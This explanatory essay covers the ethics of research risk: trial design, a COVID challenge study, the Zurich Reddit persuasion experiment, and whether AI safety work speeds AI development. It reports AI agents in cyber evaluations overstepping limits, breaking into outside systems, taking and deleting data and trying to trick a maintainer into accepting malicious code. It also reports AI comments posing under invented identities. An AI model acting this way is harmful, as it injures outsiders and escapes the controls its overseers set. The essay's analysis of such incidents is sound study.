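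The ethicists Charles Weijer and Paul Miller make this separation a rule. *The risk-benefit task of research ethics committees* describes their method, component analysis, which forbids using the benefits of one procedure to justify the risks of another. A procedure is therapeutic if there is reason to believe that it may directly benefit the participant. Such a procedure must be consistent with competent care, its risks must be reasonable in relation to the participant's possible benefit, and it must satisfy clinical equipoise, meaning that experts honestly disagree about which treatment is better. For non-therapeutic procedures, researchers must minimise the risks and justify those risks by the knowledge gained. If the participants are vulnerable, these procedures may carry no more than a minor increase over minimal risk.

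David Wendler and Franklin Miller proposed the net-risks test. A research ethics board first asks whether each procedure's risks to the participant exceed its possible benefits, given the alternatives available outside the study. Any excess is a net risk. The board then asks whether the net risks are low enough, both individually and combined, and whether the study's value to society justifies them.

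The two methods differ on a trial of a new hay fever pill. For two weeks in the pollen season, half the participants take the pill and half take a placebo, although ordinary antihistamines already work. Everyone also gives two extra blood samples. Both methods treat the samples as a small burden that the knowledge gained has to justify. But no expert thinks a placebo is as good as an antihistamine, so the trial fails component analysis for lack of equipoise, even if the symptoms are mild. Under the net-risks test, the placebo group's two weeks without relief are a small net risk, which the board may allow if the participants agree and a placebo comparison is scientifically valuable.

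The methods differ because their proponents disagree about what doctors owe patients who take part in research. Weijer and Paul Miller think the duty to offer competent treatment continues during a trial. The other side replies that research already departs from ordinary care whenever it takes an extra blood sample. *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks* explains that clinicians consider an intervention inappropriate if it poses any net risk, whereas research may impose net risks if they are low enough.

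The hay fever case favours the net-risks test, because the trial does not seem to wrong adults who knowingly accept two weeks of sneezing. But if a trial withholds treatment for severe depression, equipoise clearly forbids it, while the net-risks test depends on an estimate of how many participants will come to serious harm. *Three Steps* leaves it to future research to determine how best to estimate the size of net risks, so two boards could apply the same test and disagree.

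### What participants in early cancer trials can expect

Participants in a phase 1 cancer trial bear some of the likely harms and may receive some of the unlikely benefits. In *Risks and benefits of phase 1 oncology trials, 1991 through 2002*, Horstmann, McCabe and colleagues (2005) reviewed all the adult trials sponsored by one programme at the US National Cancer Institute. Chihara and colleagues (2022) later analysed the programme's trials for solid tumours from 2000 to 2019.

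| | Horstmann and colleagues | Chihara and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 460 | 465 |
| Participants | 11,935 | 13,847 |
| Complete or partial response | 10.6% | 12.2% |
| Complete response | 3.1% | 2.7% |
| Treatment-related death | 0.49% | 0.7% |

A complete response means the tumour disappeared, and HealthDay's *Phase I Cancer Trials More Effective Than Thought* describes a partial response as a 50% reduction. The older trials had about 22 responses for every death from the treatment. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because Chihara and colleagues left out blood cancers and counted deaths that were only possibly due to the treatment.

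The balance of benefit and risk seems to have improved. Chihara and colleagues found that the response rate rose from 9.6% in 2000–05 to 18.0% in 2013–19, with no clear change in treatment-related deaths. *Early Phase Clinical Trials Are Significantly Safer* reports that, in a separate review of 213 trials, the rate of deaths caused by the drug fell from 1.1% in 1991–94 to 0.06% in 1999–2002. The later rate of 0.7% found by Chihara and colleagues suggests that the 0.06% rate didn't last or wasn't typical.

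These averages can mislead a patient who is considering a particular trial. In Chihara's data, 15.8% of patients given combinations of drugs responded, compared with 3.5% of those given a single drug. *Clinical outcome and prognostic factors*, a study of patients at the Royal Marsden Hospital in London, found a response rate of 19.7% for treatments that included chemotherapy and 3.6% for those that didn't. A consent form that gave the chance of a response as one in eight would greatly overstate it for a patient taking one new drug alone.

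Ethicists disagree about whether a board may count the hope of a response as a benefit. Supporters point out that the patients usually have no standard treatment left, and that a 12% chance of shrinking a tumour is worth something to a person dying of it. Franklin Miller and Steven Joffe argued in 2008 that patients who join for this reason may understand their position well. Critics reply that a smaller tumour doesn't always mean a longer life, and that the low starting doses may be too weak to help. At the Royal Marsden, half the patients survived less than 43 weeks, so days in hospital for extra tests took up a noticeable part of the time they had left.

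For adults, it helps to separate the board's decision from the patient's. The board can approve a trial if the knowledge it would produce is enough on its own to justify the net risks. If the board also counted the hope of benefit to patients, an overoptimistic estimate could get a scientifically weak trial approved. A patient who has been told the odds honestly can still reasonably see the trial as the best option left.

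This solution doesn't work for children, because US rules generally allow research that exposes them to more than slightly raised risk only if it offers them a prospect of direct benefit. *Risk and surrogate benefit for pediatric Phase I trials in oncology* pooled results from 167 trials and found a response rate of 27.9% for blood cancers but 3.17% for solid tumours. A trial's approval can therefore depend on whether a 3% chance of tumour shrinkage counts as a real prospect of benefit. Almost any experimental drug will qualify if it does, but children with solid tumours may have to wait much longer for new treatments if it doesn't.

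### Infecting healthy volunteers

The volunteers in the UK's COVID-19 challenge trial had no illness to treat. Early in the pandemic, the government's Vaccine Taskforce commissioned a group of institutions to develop a way to infect people deliberately and safely. *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies* lists the aims as studying early immune responses and viral growth, testing diagnostics and potentially evaluating vaccines.

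*Temporal dynamics of antigen-specific T cell expansion in primary SARS-CoV-2 infection* describes a study in which 36 healthy adults aged 18 to 30 agreed to have the virus dripped into their noses. A specialist ethics committee approved the study, and the volunteers stayed in single rooms in a high-containment unit. Screening included blood tests, chest X-rays and heart scans to exclude anyone at known risk of severe disease. Two volunteers turned out to have developed antibodies before receiving the virus, so the analysis covered 34.

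Killingley and colleagues published the results in 2022. Eighteen of the 34 became infected, or 53%, a figure also given in *Controlled human infection models in COVID-19 and tuberculosis*. Sixteen of the 18 had mild to moderate symptoms. Fifteen lost some or all of their sense of smell, or found it distorted, in some cases for months. There were no serious adverse events.

The absence of serious events in the trial's 18 infections is weak evidence of safety by itself. If each infection had carried a 15% chance of a serious event, there would still have been about a 5% chance of seeing none. Stronger evidence came from outside the trial, where millions of infections had shown by 2021 that healthy young adults rarely became severely ill.

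Some harms were harder to foresee. *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study* followed the volunteers for about a year and found that those who became infected scored slightly lower on cognitive tests than those who didn't. None of the volunteers reported lasting problems with memory or thinking. The groups were small, and who became infected depended on chance or the volunteers' own immune systems rather than random assignment, so the virus may not have caused the difference. But a consent form written in 2020 could hardly have described this risk except as an unknown.

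When ethicists first debated challenge trials in 2020, the main argument for them was speed. A challenge trial could test a vaccine on a few dozen volunteers in weeks, without waiting for thousands of people to catch the disease naturally. Bringing an effective vaccine forward by even a few days could save many lives. But the first volunteer in the UK study received the virus on 6 March 2021, three months after the country began vaccinating people, so this benefit was no longer available.

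The trial produced useful knowledge about how quickly the virus grows in the nose and throat, and showed that rapid home tests detect most infectious people. *Human challenge models for vaccine development* adds findings on transmission and on brief infections that the body clears before symptoms or antibodies appear. It describes testing new vaccines and antivirals as a longer-term aim. Such testing has proved difficult because researchers in Oxford later failed to cause sustained infections in people who already had some immunity, even at much higher doses.

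So the volunteers bore roughly the harm they had been told to expect, but the benefit was much smaller than the one that had made challenge trials seem urgent. The decision may still have been right, because in early 2020 nobody knew whether the first vaccines would work, and a challenge model would have been far more valuable if they had failed. But the project's value depended on speed, so the case for infecting people needed reassessing once the first vaccines had succeeded. By then the expected benefits were basic science and preparation for later vaccines, which may well have been enough to justify infecting 36 consenting adults with a low risk of serious illness.

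### Doing harm and failing to benefit

The volunteers' consent matters so much because most people think that harming someone is worse than failing to help them. The philosopher Philippa Foot compared two rescues. In one, a driver hurrying to save five people from drowning has no time to stop for a sixth person in danger elsewhere. In the other, a trapped man blocks the only road to the five, and the driver would have to run him over. One person dies and five live in both cases, yet most people would allow only the first rescue.

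A funder that turns down a promising trial resembles the first driver, because it leaves future patients without a benefit, while a researcher who infects people without their knowledge resembles the second. If the distinction is sound, researchers can't justify such infections just because they would help cure a somewhat larger number of patients.

Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, reject the distinction. They point out that a patient who dies for lack of a drug loses as much as one who dies in a trial. The distinction is also hard to draw in research. If people in the placebo group of the hay fever trial would otherwise have taken an antihistamine, joining leaves them worse off. By the counterfactual measure that is a harm, even though the trial seems only to withhold a benefit from them.

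Defenders of the distinction reply that without it people would have little claim to their own bodies. Any hospital patient could be made a research subject whenever the expected benefits outweighed the expected harms. They argue that this protection is valuable even if it sometimes prevents research that would save lives, since anyone could become a patient or a research subject.

Hardly anyone thinks the ban on imposing harm is absolute. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into a locked cabin and burns the owner's furniture to keep warm. The hiker may do this without permission, but should pay for the damage afterwards. A large gain to one person can therefore justify a small harm to another who hasn't agreed.

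The hiker is excused because they can't ask the owner, have no other way to survive and can make up for the loss. These conditions are often missing in research. An experiment's low chance of success may matter less. If breaking in gave the hiker only a 1% chance of survival, most of us would still allow it, because a 1% chance of saving a life outweighs some burnt furniture. The problem is usually that researchers could have asked someone or chosen a less harmful method.

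It also matters whether the project uses the person it harms. The study needs the deceived prisoners because the researchers learn from them, but a laboratory doesn't need the neighbors who suffer from its fumes. Many philosophers think that harming someone by using them for research needs a stronger justification than causing the same harm as a side effect. Even on that view, a side effect can be wrong if the researchers could easily have prevented it.

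### An AI persuasion experiment on Reddit

Over about four months, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI models to post more than 1,700 comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion, invite others to challenge it and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. They did this without telling anyone and against the forum's rules on AI-generated comments. In April 2025 the forum's moderators told users that some of them had been arguing with AI models.

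Some comments were written as if by a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a second AI model guessed the other user's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts so that the reply could be tailored to them. The researchers' instructions to one of the models falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

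The researchers argued that society urgently needs to know how persuasive AI can be in real debates, so that it can defend itself against people who would use AI to manipulate others. People who know they are debating a machine may respond differently, so asking for consent would have spoiled the experiment. The researchers said they had read every comment before posting it, to screen out anything harmful. In a draft paper, they reported that between 9% and 18% of the AI comments earned a delta, compared with about 3% of comments by human users. But the human comments weren't part of a randomised comparison, and nobody could check how many of the other accounts were human.

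Many users and ethicists were appalled. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company would make formal legal demands. The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but considered the risks minimal and thought suppressing the results would be out of proportion to their importance. The university said its ethics committee had advised the team beforehand to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but this advice wasn't binding. The researchers eventually decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter reviews and consultation with online communities before future experiments.

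Deception can wrong people without injuring them, and the definition of minimal risk isn't designed to cover such wrongs. Users in the experiment had told personal stories to what they believed was a fellow victim, and the team had profiled some of them without permission. The commission may still have been right to call the harm minimal if harm means only lasting damage, since strangers deceive each other online every day.

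The study is harder to justify when compared with its alternatives. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had already tested how persuasive its models were using archived posts from the same forum, without making anyone there an unwitting subject. Researchers could also recruit volunteers for a study of online debate and tell them that some participants may be AI systems. Neither method is as realistic as a live forum, so the Zurich design did offer some extra knowledge. But the deception added only that realism, which is a much smaller benefit than everything society might gain from understanding AI persuasion.

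Whether to publish was a separate question, because the harm to users had already happened. Withholding the results lost most of the remaining benefit. The moderators' best argument against publication was that it would reward the team and encourage others to experiment on people without asking them.

### When AI safety tests reach outsiders

The Reddit researchers intended to affect people who hadn't agreed to it. In 2026, AI safety tests also affected such people, though nobody had planned it. These tests use AI agents, which are models that act on their own over many steps. Evaluators have the agents attack simulated computer systems to learn how dangerous a model could be before the public gets access to it.

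In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, disclosed that some of its agents had gone beyond such a simulation. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran one exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of the runs agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused it.

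Ten runs out of 122 is 8%, but this isn't a rate for ordinary use, because AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyber misuse. In some runs, a faulty task description had also led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules. The rate varied greatly between models, at nine runs out of 43 for Mythos 5 and one out of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the actions also belonged to a single connected series, so they aren't independent events.

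AISI found no real-world harm, though it said that some actions had limited effects and that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow. It notified GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and inform the users the agents had contacted. Those users had still spent time on a fraud that a government test had caused, and they were protected largely by their own caution.

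On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the company's models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and traced the incidents to six. The models had internet access by mistake, and neither Anthropic nor the outside firm that built the tests had noticed. At one organisation, the models obtained passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another incident, malicious software from a test ran on 15 outside systems, and the model used what it obtained there to enter a security company's infrastructure. By publication, Anthropic had made contact with two of the organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion.

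Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a review of a few hundred runs would probably have found nothing. Even the large review was incomplete, because Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no others of similar severity. In its fuller account, Anthropic also reported that the model in the first case downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, which is worse than the July description suggested.

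Officials defend such tests by arguing that the public is safer if evaluators discover dangerous behaviour first. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, told The Indian Express that identifying new behaviour like this was "exactly what AISI was set up to do". This argument has some merit, because the incidents revealed behaviour that would be far more dangerous in a widely available system, and a ban on testing would leave outsiders exposed to models that nobody had examined.

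But this justifies testing in general, and the harm to outsiders came from particular choices about how to test. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. It had judged open access acceptable for earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. These tests would therefore fail the Common Rule's first condition, minimising risk, however valuable the knowledge. The rule didn't apply to them and would fit poorly anyway, because it protects the people researchers study. Here the researchers were studying models, and the maintainer and the three organisations were more like people living near a laboratory.

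Both organisations have since changed their practice. AISI stopped the evaluation within about an hour of the security alert and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. In October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced monitoring during the tests and changed how it designs them, and that it could now resume most of the paused tests.

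Anthropic paused its cyber tests too, and some of its higher-risk training for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the conditions under which it restarted them. Tests now run without internet access by default, and evaluators have to confirm this before each one. They must also tell the model what is off limits, make sure the task has a legitimate solution, and stop any run that goes out of bounds. Anthropic asks outside testers of its unreleased models to follow the same practices if they work with reduced cyber safeguards. It has also given METR, an independent evaluation group, access to its records and staff for an investigation.

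The new controls have drawbacks. A sealed environment is less realistic, so a test may miss something that an attacker with internet access could do, and AISI's highest-risk tests stopped for about two months. Anyone those tests would have protected went without that protection during the delay. But the delay withheld a benefit for a limited time, while the open connections exposed outsiders to intrusions they knew nothing about. Where a test needs the internet, Anthropic says it will work with the evaluators to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its task.

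## How much does AI safety research speed up AI development?

If a safety technique brings dangerous AI forward by a week, nobody will notice the lost time. When an AI safety test breaks into someone's computer, investigators can find out what it did there, but a speed-up leaves no such evidence. People who have tried to estimate how much time is lost this way disagree widely.

Safety research can speed up AI development in several ways, most directly by producing methods that also improve performance. One example comes from scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully judge. One approach is to give a model feedback on each step of its reasoning as well as on its final answer, which also helps it solve math problems correctly. *Safetywashing* reports that researchers increasingly use the term "scalable oversight" for this kind of feedback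 and for work on raising math scores.

Safety work can also make a product more useful, as RLHF did for ChatGPT, or help engineers design a better model, as happened with an architecture called H3.

A safety benchmark can become a target for developers. GPQA consists of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Safetywashing*, its creators hoped that its difficulty "should enable realistic scalable oversight experiments", in which experts try to get truthful answers from AI systems that know more than they do. Experts got 65% of the questions right, while skilled people from other fields got only 34%, even with internet access and an average of more than half an hour per question. Hard questions are also useful for comparing advanced models. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) calls GPQA Diamond, the 198 hardest questions, a standard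 test for them. GPT-4 scored 39%, where guessing would give 25%, and later models have done much better. But a benchmark speeds up AI only if it changes what developers build. They had plenty of other hard tests to aim at, so GPQA probably contributed little.

Safety research can lead a company to release a system sooner by reassuring it about the risks, even if the research doesn't make the system more capable. Suppose a company will release a model only if it puts the chance of a disaster below 1%. If safety research cuts the chance from 3% to 0.9%, the company releases the model, and the public faces a 0.9% risk that it didn't face before. Cases are hard to document because companies rarely reveal what they would have released without a particular piece of research. The closest is Anthropic's pause after its test incidents, which would presumably have lasted longer without the new controls,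 though these only let Anthropic resume existing work.

### From interpretability to a new architecture

Nearly all leading language models use an architecture called the Transformer. It reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a mechanism called attention compares each token with the earlier ones. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. State space models need less computation because they read the tokens in order and keep a running summary of fixed size. In 2022, however, they were clearly worse at language than Transformers.

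Interpretability researchers at Anthropic found parts of Transformers they called induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it then will follow it again. The researchers argued that induction heads might explain most of a model's ability to pick up patterns from its input without further training.

*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used this work to find out what state space models lacked. In one test, a model saw a string of letters containing a special marker, which appeared again at the end. The model had to name the letter that had followed the marker the first time. Two existing state space designs were right 36% and 7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. In the other test, the model saw pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3" and had to recall the number paired with a given letter. The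 same designs scored 86% and 78%, while attention scored 100% on both tests.

The team concluded that the older designs couldn't reliably recall what came after a particular event or compare tokens far apart in the text. Their new layer, H3, has a short memory for recent tokens and a long one for the whole text. It multiplies signals together to control what it stores and when it retrieves it. For example, if the previous token was "a" and the current one is 2, H3 stores the 2 and retrieves it when "a" appears again. H3 scored 100% and 99.8% on the two tests.

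The team also compared small models on ordinary web text using perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token (lower is better).

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| S4D (older state space design) | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces (older state space design) | 24.0 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | 19.6 |

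H3 alone closed most of the gap with the Transformer. But the version that beat the Transformer also had two attention layers, and an older design with the same addition did almost as well. The insight from interpretability therefore mattered much less for the most successful version.

Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, built on H3's design and again used the induction-head task to decide what to improve. Their main new idea was selectivity, which lets the model remember or forget a token depending on its content. A 3-billion-parameter Mamba model matched Transformers twice its size, and Mamba generated text about five times as fast as Transformers of similar size. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes NVIDIA's 550-billion-parameter model, which combines Mamba with attention. NVIDIA claims five times the output speed of other leading open models at similar accuracy, although the model also uses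 other efficiency techniques.

So a finding from interpretability contributed to a line of work that reached a very large model within four years. In 2023, researchers could still argue that no advance credited to interpretability had lasted as models grew. Nemotron makes that harder to argue. The effect on the pace of AI may still be tiny. State space research was already under way, and *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of the field, points out that H3 came before selectivity. Engineers might also have found the same weaknesses with a different test a few months later.

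### What did ChatGPT owe to RLHF?

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021 with a safety purpose in mind. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was for people to judge its actions and train it towards the ones they liked. He expected this to run into trouble once the systems did things that people couldn't evaluate. He was interested in remedies such as having AI systems help the human judges, or argue against each other in front of them. But in 2017 most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in fixing its deeper flaws. He hoped a working version would change this.

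The first project, in 2017, went better than Christiano expected, but an early trial with language models looked unpromising. A larger team under Geoffrey Irving completed its first language project in 2019. Christiano then took over the team, and some of its members started turning RLHF into a product, which led to the tuned versions of GPT-3. OpenAI used RLHF again in ChatGPT, released in November 2022. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within about two months.

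Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, attributes most of that success to RLHF, which he considers almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He argues that earlier companies had struggled to stop their chatbots from making offensive statements, and that RLHF gave OpenAI much finer control. If so, RLHF hastened the release both by improving the product and by making the company less afraid of embarrassment. Habryka had been warning for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models, so he wasn't arguing only with hindsight.

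Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had simply trained it to imitate good conversations. It was free, easy to use, and designed for the public rather than software developers. The underlying model had also improved a lot since GPT-3, which most people hadn't noticed until they tried ChatGPT.

OpenAI trained one model on answers that people had rated highly and a later one with RLHF, which allows a rough comparison. Christiano saw real but modest differences between the two. Another participant in the debate, who had tested the first model in conversation, found ChatGPT far better. OpenAI may have trained the models on different data, so neither impression isolates the effect of RLHF.

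Habryka found further evidence in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened some users in early 2023. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka considered the result "economically unviable". The reply was that Microsoft may just have trained it badly, since earlier models without RLHF didn't repeat themselves the way Bing did. But a model can do well on standard tests and still behave terribly when thousands of users try to provoke it, so the modest differences Christiano saw may understate RLHF's value to a company worried about its reputation.

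### Days, weeks or months

The two men also estimated how much sooner advanced AI would arrive:

| Whose guess | What caused the speed-up | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–20 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |

These are informal guesses from an online argument, and Christiano called his first one a wild guess. He thought he had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over four years, and 0.3% of that time is about four days. The figure includes his work on training language models, which he considers a better target for critics than RLHF.

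The rows of the table measure different things. A speed-up from releasing ChatGPT isn't all due to RLHF, and much of the RLHF research happened after Christiano left. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. Half of his estimated speed-up is 4 to 8 weeks, many times the few days Christiano attributed to his own part in the work.

Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so the extra $10 billion that both men attributed to ChatGPT would be 2–5% of it. If investment were doubling every year, a lasting 2% increase would put spending about a week and a half ahead of schedule, and a lasting 5% increase would put it nearly four weeks ahead. AI progress would speed up by less than that, because it also depends on skilled people and each extra dollar adds less than the last. Christiano guessed that AI would arrive 1 to 2 weeks sooner if the increase were lasting,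 and less than a week sooner if the money came in a single year.

Habryka thought this money would go much more directly towards advanced AI than most investment does, so it would count for three to five times as much. Multiplying Christiano's 1 to 2 weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Much of the rest of Habryka's estimate comes from the possibility that ChatGPT set off a race between Microsoft and Google.

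The main difficulty is working out what would have happened without ChatGPT. Christiano thought the public would have discovered how good language models had become by the time OpenAI released GPT-4, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If the same boom had started then, the release of ChatGPT could have brought AI forward by 15 weeks at most, and Habryka's upper figure would be slightly too high. A larger effect would require lasting changes, such as a race that GPT-4 wouldn't have started. This limit doesn't apply to RLHF itself, because GPT-4 also used RLHF.

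It is also unclear who else would have developed RLHF. Christiano thought John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if colleagues had warned him about the commercial effects. He wanted examples from laboratories with no connection to Christiano. The only other laboratory he could name that had set up its own RLHF was Anthropic, and many of its staff came from OpenAI.

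It is also easy to give too much credit to each of many events. Christiano complained that applying Habryka's reasoning to GPT-3, good computer chips and Google's decisions would explain far more variation in AI investment than there was. He later conceded part of the point. If 100 independent events each move investment up or down by $10 billion, they typically move the total by about $100 billion, because the ups and downs partly cancel out. So a $10 billion effect isn't implausible just because many other events mattered.

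Christiano expects safety research to account for only a small part of AI progress, because safety researchers are few, they aren't trying to speed AI up, and extra people add less in a crowded field. He may well be right about the typical project. But if Habryka is even roughly right, a single technique can speed up AI more than hundreds of ordinary projects. The harm would then vary widely between projects, and a funder that judged safety research by the typical project would underestimate the total harm.

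### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

*Safetywashing* systematically examines a related question, whether models that score well on safety tests are simply the more capable ones. The study used 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of general ability, covering areas such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. It put the tests on the same scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71% of the variation, and the study used it as each model's capabilities score.

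The study then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relationship, and −100% means the reverse order. A higher safety score always means a safer model. For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%. The study counted anything below 40% as low.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
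|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used in oversight research | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Expert science questions, used in oversight research | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resisting automated attacks on safeguards | −28.4% |
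| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just agreeing with the user | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the benchmarks mostly tracked capabilities. In some areas, the result depended on the measure. For calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, one common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another had only 20.1%. The Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy. A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time and a model that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time are both perfectly calibrated, but the accuracy part of the score, p(1 − p), is 0.24 for the first and 0.09 for the second. Lower is better, so a company could report the second model as a safety improvement although its calibration was no better.

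None of this shows that safety research makes AI more capable. Models trained with more computing power do better on capability tests and on many safety tests, so scores on both would rise together even if safety research had no effect on either. The study treats capability as the cause and the higher safety score as the result.

Comparing different models also can't show what a technique does to a particular model. For example, more capable models tend to give answers that people prefer, but training GPT-3 to do so with RLHF at first lowered some of its ability scores. To measure RLHF's effect, researchers would have to train the same model with and without it, and even that wouldn't capture any effect on investment. Nor does a low correlation rule out that a project speeds up AI. Better resistance to attacks may not make a model more capable, but it may lead a company to release the model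 sooner.

With only 26 models, the percentages are also imprecise. Even if the models were independent, a measured correlation of 40% would be compatible with a true one from about zero to 70%, and the uncertainty is greater because many of the models came from the same few families. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the relationships may have changed since. The study suggests that some older tests of resistance to trick questions once measured something distinct but no longer did, and it recommends checking the correlations regularly as training methods change.

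### When AI systems do the research

AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, and they could speed up safety work and capabilities work by different amounts. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure. Researchers can test directly whether a model is faster, but a model that seems to behave better may have learned to hide its misbehaviour. They also point out that there is little evidence on whether AI tools help safety teams as much as other teams.

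Chan and colleagues recommend that companies test AI systems separately on safety and capabilities tasks and ask staff in each area how much the tools help. Surveys are cheap, but researchers can badly misjudge how much time they save. Randomised trials would give better answers but cost far more. They also want companies to record how researchers spend their time. If AI takes over routine coding, researchers could spend the hours they gain checking its work or building more powerful models.

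A forecast called *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* predicts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does. If capabilities research reached that speed in 2030 and safety research in 2032, capabilities would make 20 years of progress at today's pace in the meantime, while safety might make little more than two. The author scored five areas of each kind from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where a higher score means that AI could speed up the work more easily. The averages for the two groups are:

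| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 |
| Needs labour more than computing power | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 |
| Engineering more than new insight | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 |
| Low risk of sabotage by the AI | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 |
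| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

The author spent about a week on the forecast and based the scores on personal judgement and ratings by AI models, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. Still, the prediction depends heavily on the factor for clear feedback. Without it, the gap between the two groups falls from 1.24 to 0.08, while leaving out the risk of sabotage only reduces the gap to 0.94. Reversing the order of the groups would require more than doubling the weight on computing power, which holds back capabilities research much more than safety research.

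A commenter objected that testing will become slower as AI improves. Once a model can handle tasks that take a week, capabilities researchers may need weeks to find out whether a new version is better. Many alignment experiments could still use tasks that take minutes or hours. If that is right, the feedback advantage of capabilities research, which the forecast relies on, will shrink, though researchers may find quick tests that predict performance on long tasks.

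Attempts to automate safety research could speed up AI development. Software that lets AI agents design experiments, run them and analyse the results will often work just as well for capabilities research. The forecast's author acknowledges this risk but favours building such tools because they would help safety more. The author also proposes that companies give safety researchers a new model a month before using it to improve capabilities. That month would be worth ten months of work at today's pace if the model made research ten times faster, but only about five weeks if it made research 20% faster.

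The author also proposes turning more safety problems into tasks with clear numerical scores, so that AI systems can make progress on them. But an automated researcher told to raise a model's TruthfulQA score could do so by making the model more knowledgeable. It would then be doing capabilities research under a safety label, and much faster than people could.

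## When does a safety gain justify speeding up AI?

Suppose that delaying powerful AI by a year would cut the chance of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point, with each day of delay contributing equally. Bringing AI forward by three days would then add 3/365 of a point to the risk, or about 0.008 points. A safety project that brings AI forward by three days is worth doing only if its expected reduction in risk is larger than that.

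The table repeats the calculation for a year worth 10 points and for a speed-up of four weeks, because guesses about the speed-up from past work range from a few days to 16 weeks. The last column gives the break-even probability for a method that would cut the risk by 1 point if it worked.

| Assumed value of a year's delay | Assumed speed-up | Added risk | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
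| 1 point | 3 days | 0.008 points | 0.8% |
| 1 point | 4 weeks | 0.077 points | 7.7% |
| 10 points | 3 days | 0.082 points | 8.2% |
| 10 points | 4 weeks | 0.77 points | 77% |

A project with a 5% chance of success would be worth doing only in the first row. All the inputs are assumptions, because nobody has measured what a year's delay is worth. The calculation covers only the risk of catastrophe, so it leaves out any benefits AI would bring sooner, such as curing diseases.

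Christiano has complained that people who want safety researchers to avoid speeding up AI rarely offer even a rough calculation like this one. Some of them think researchers shouldn't accept faster AI progress in exchange for safety gains at all.

### Leaving capabilities unchanged

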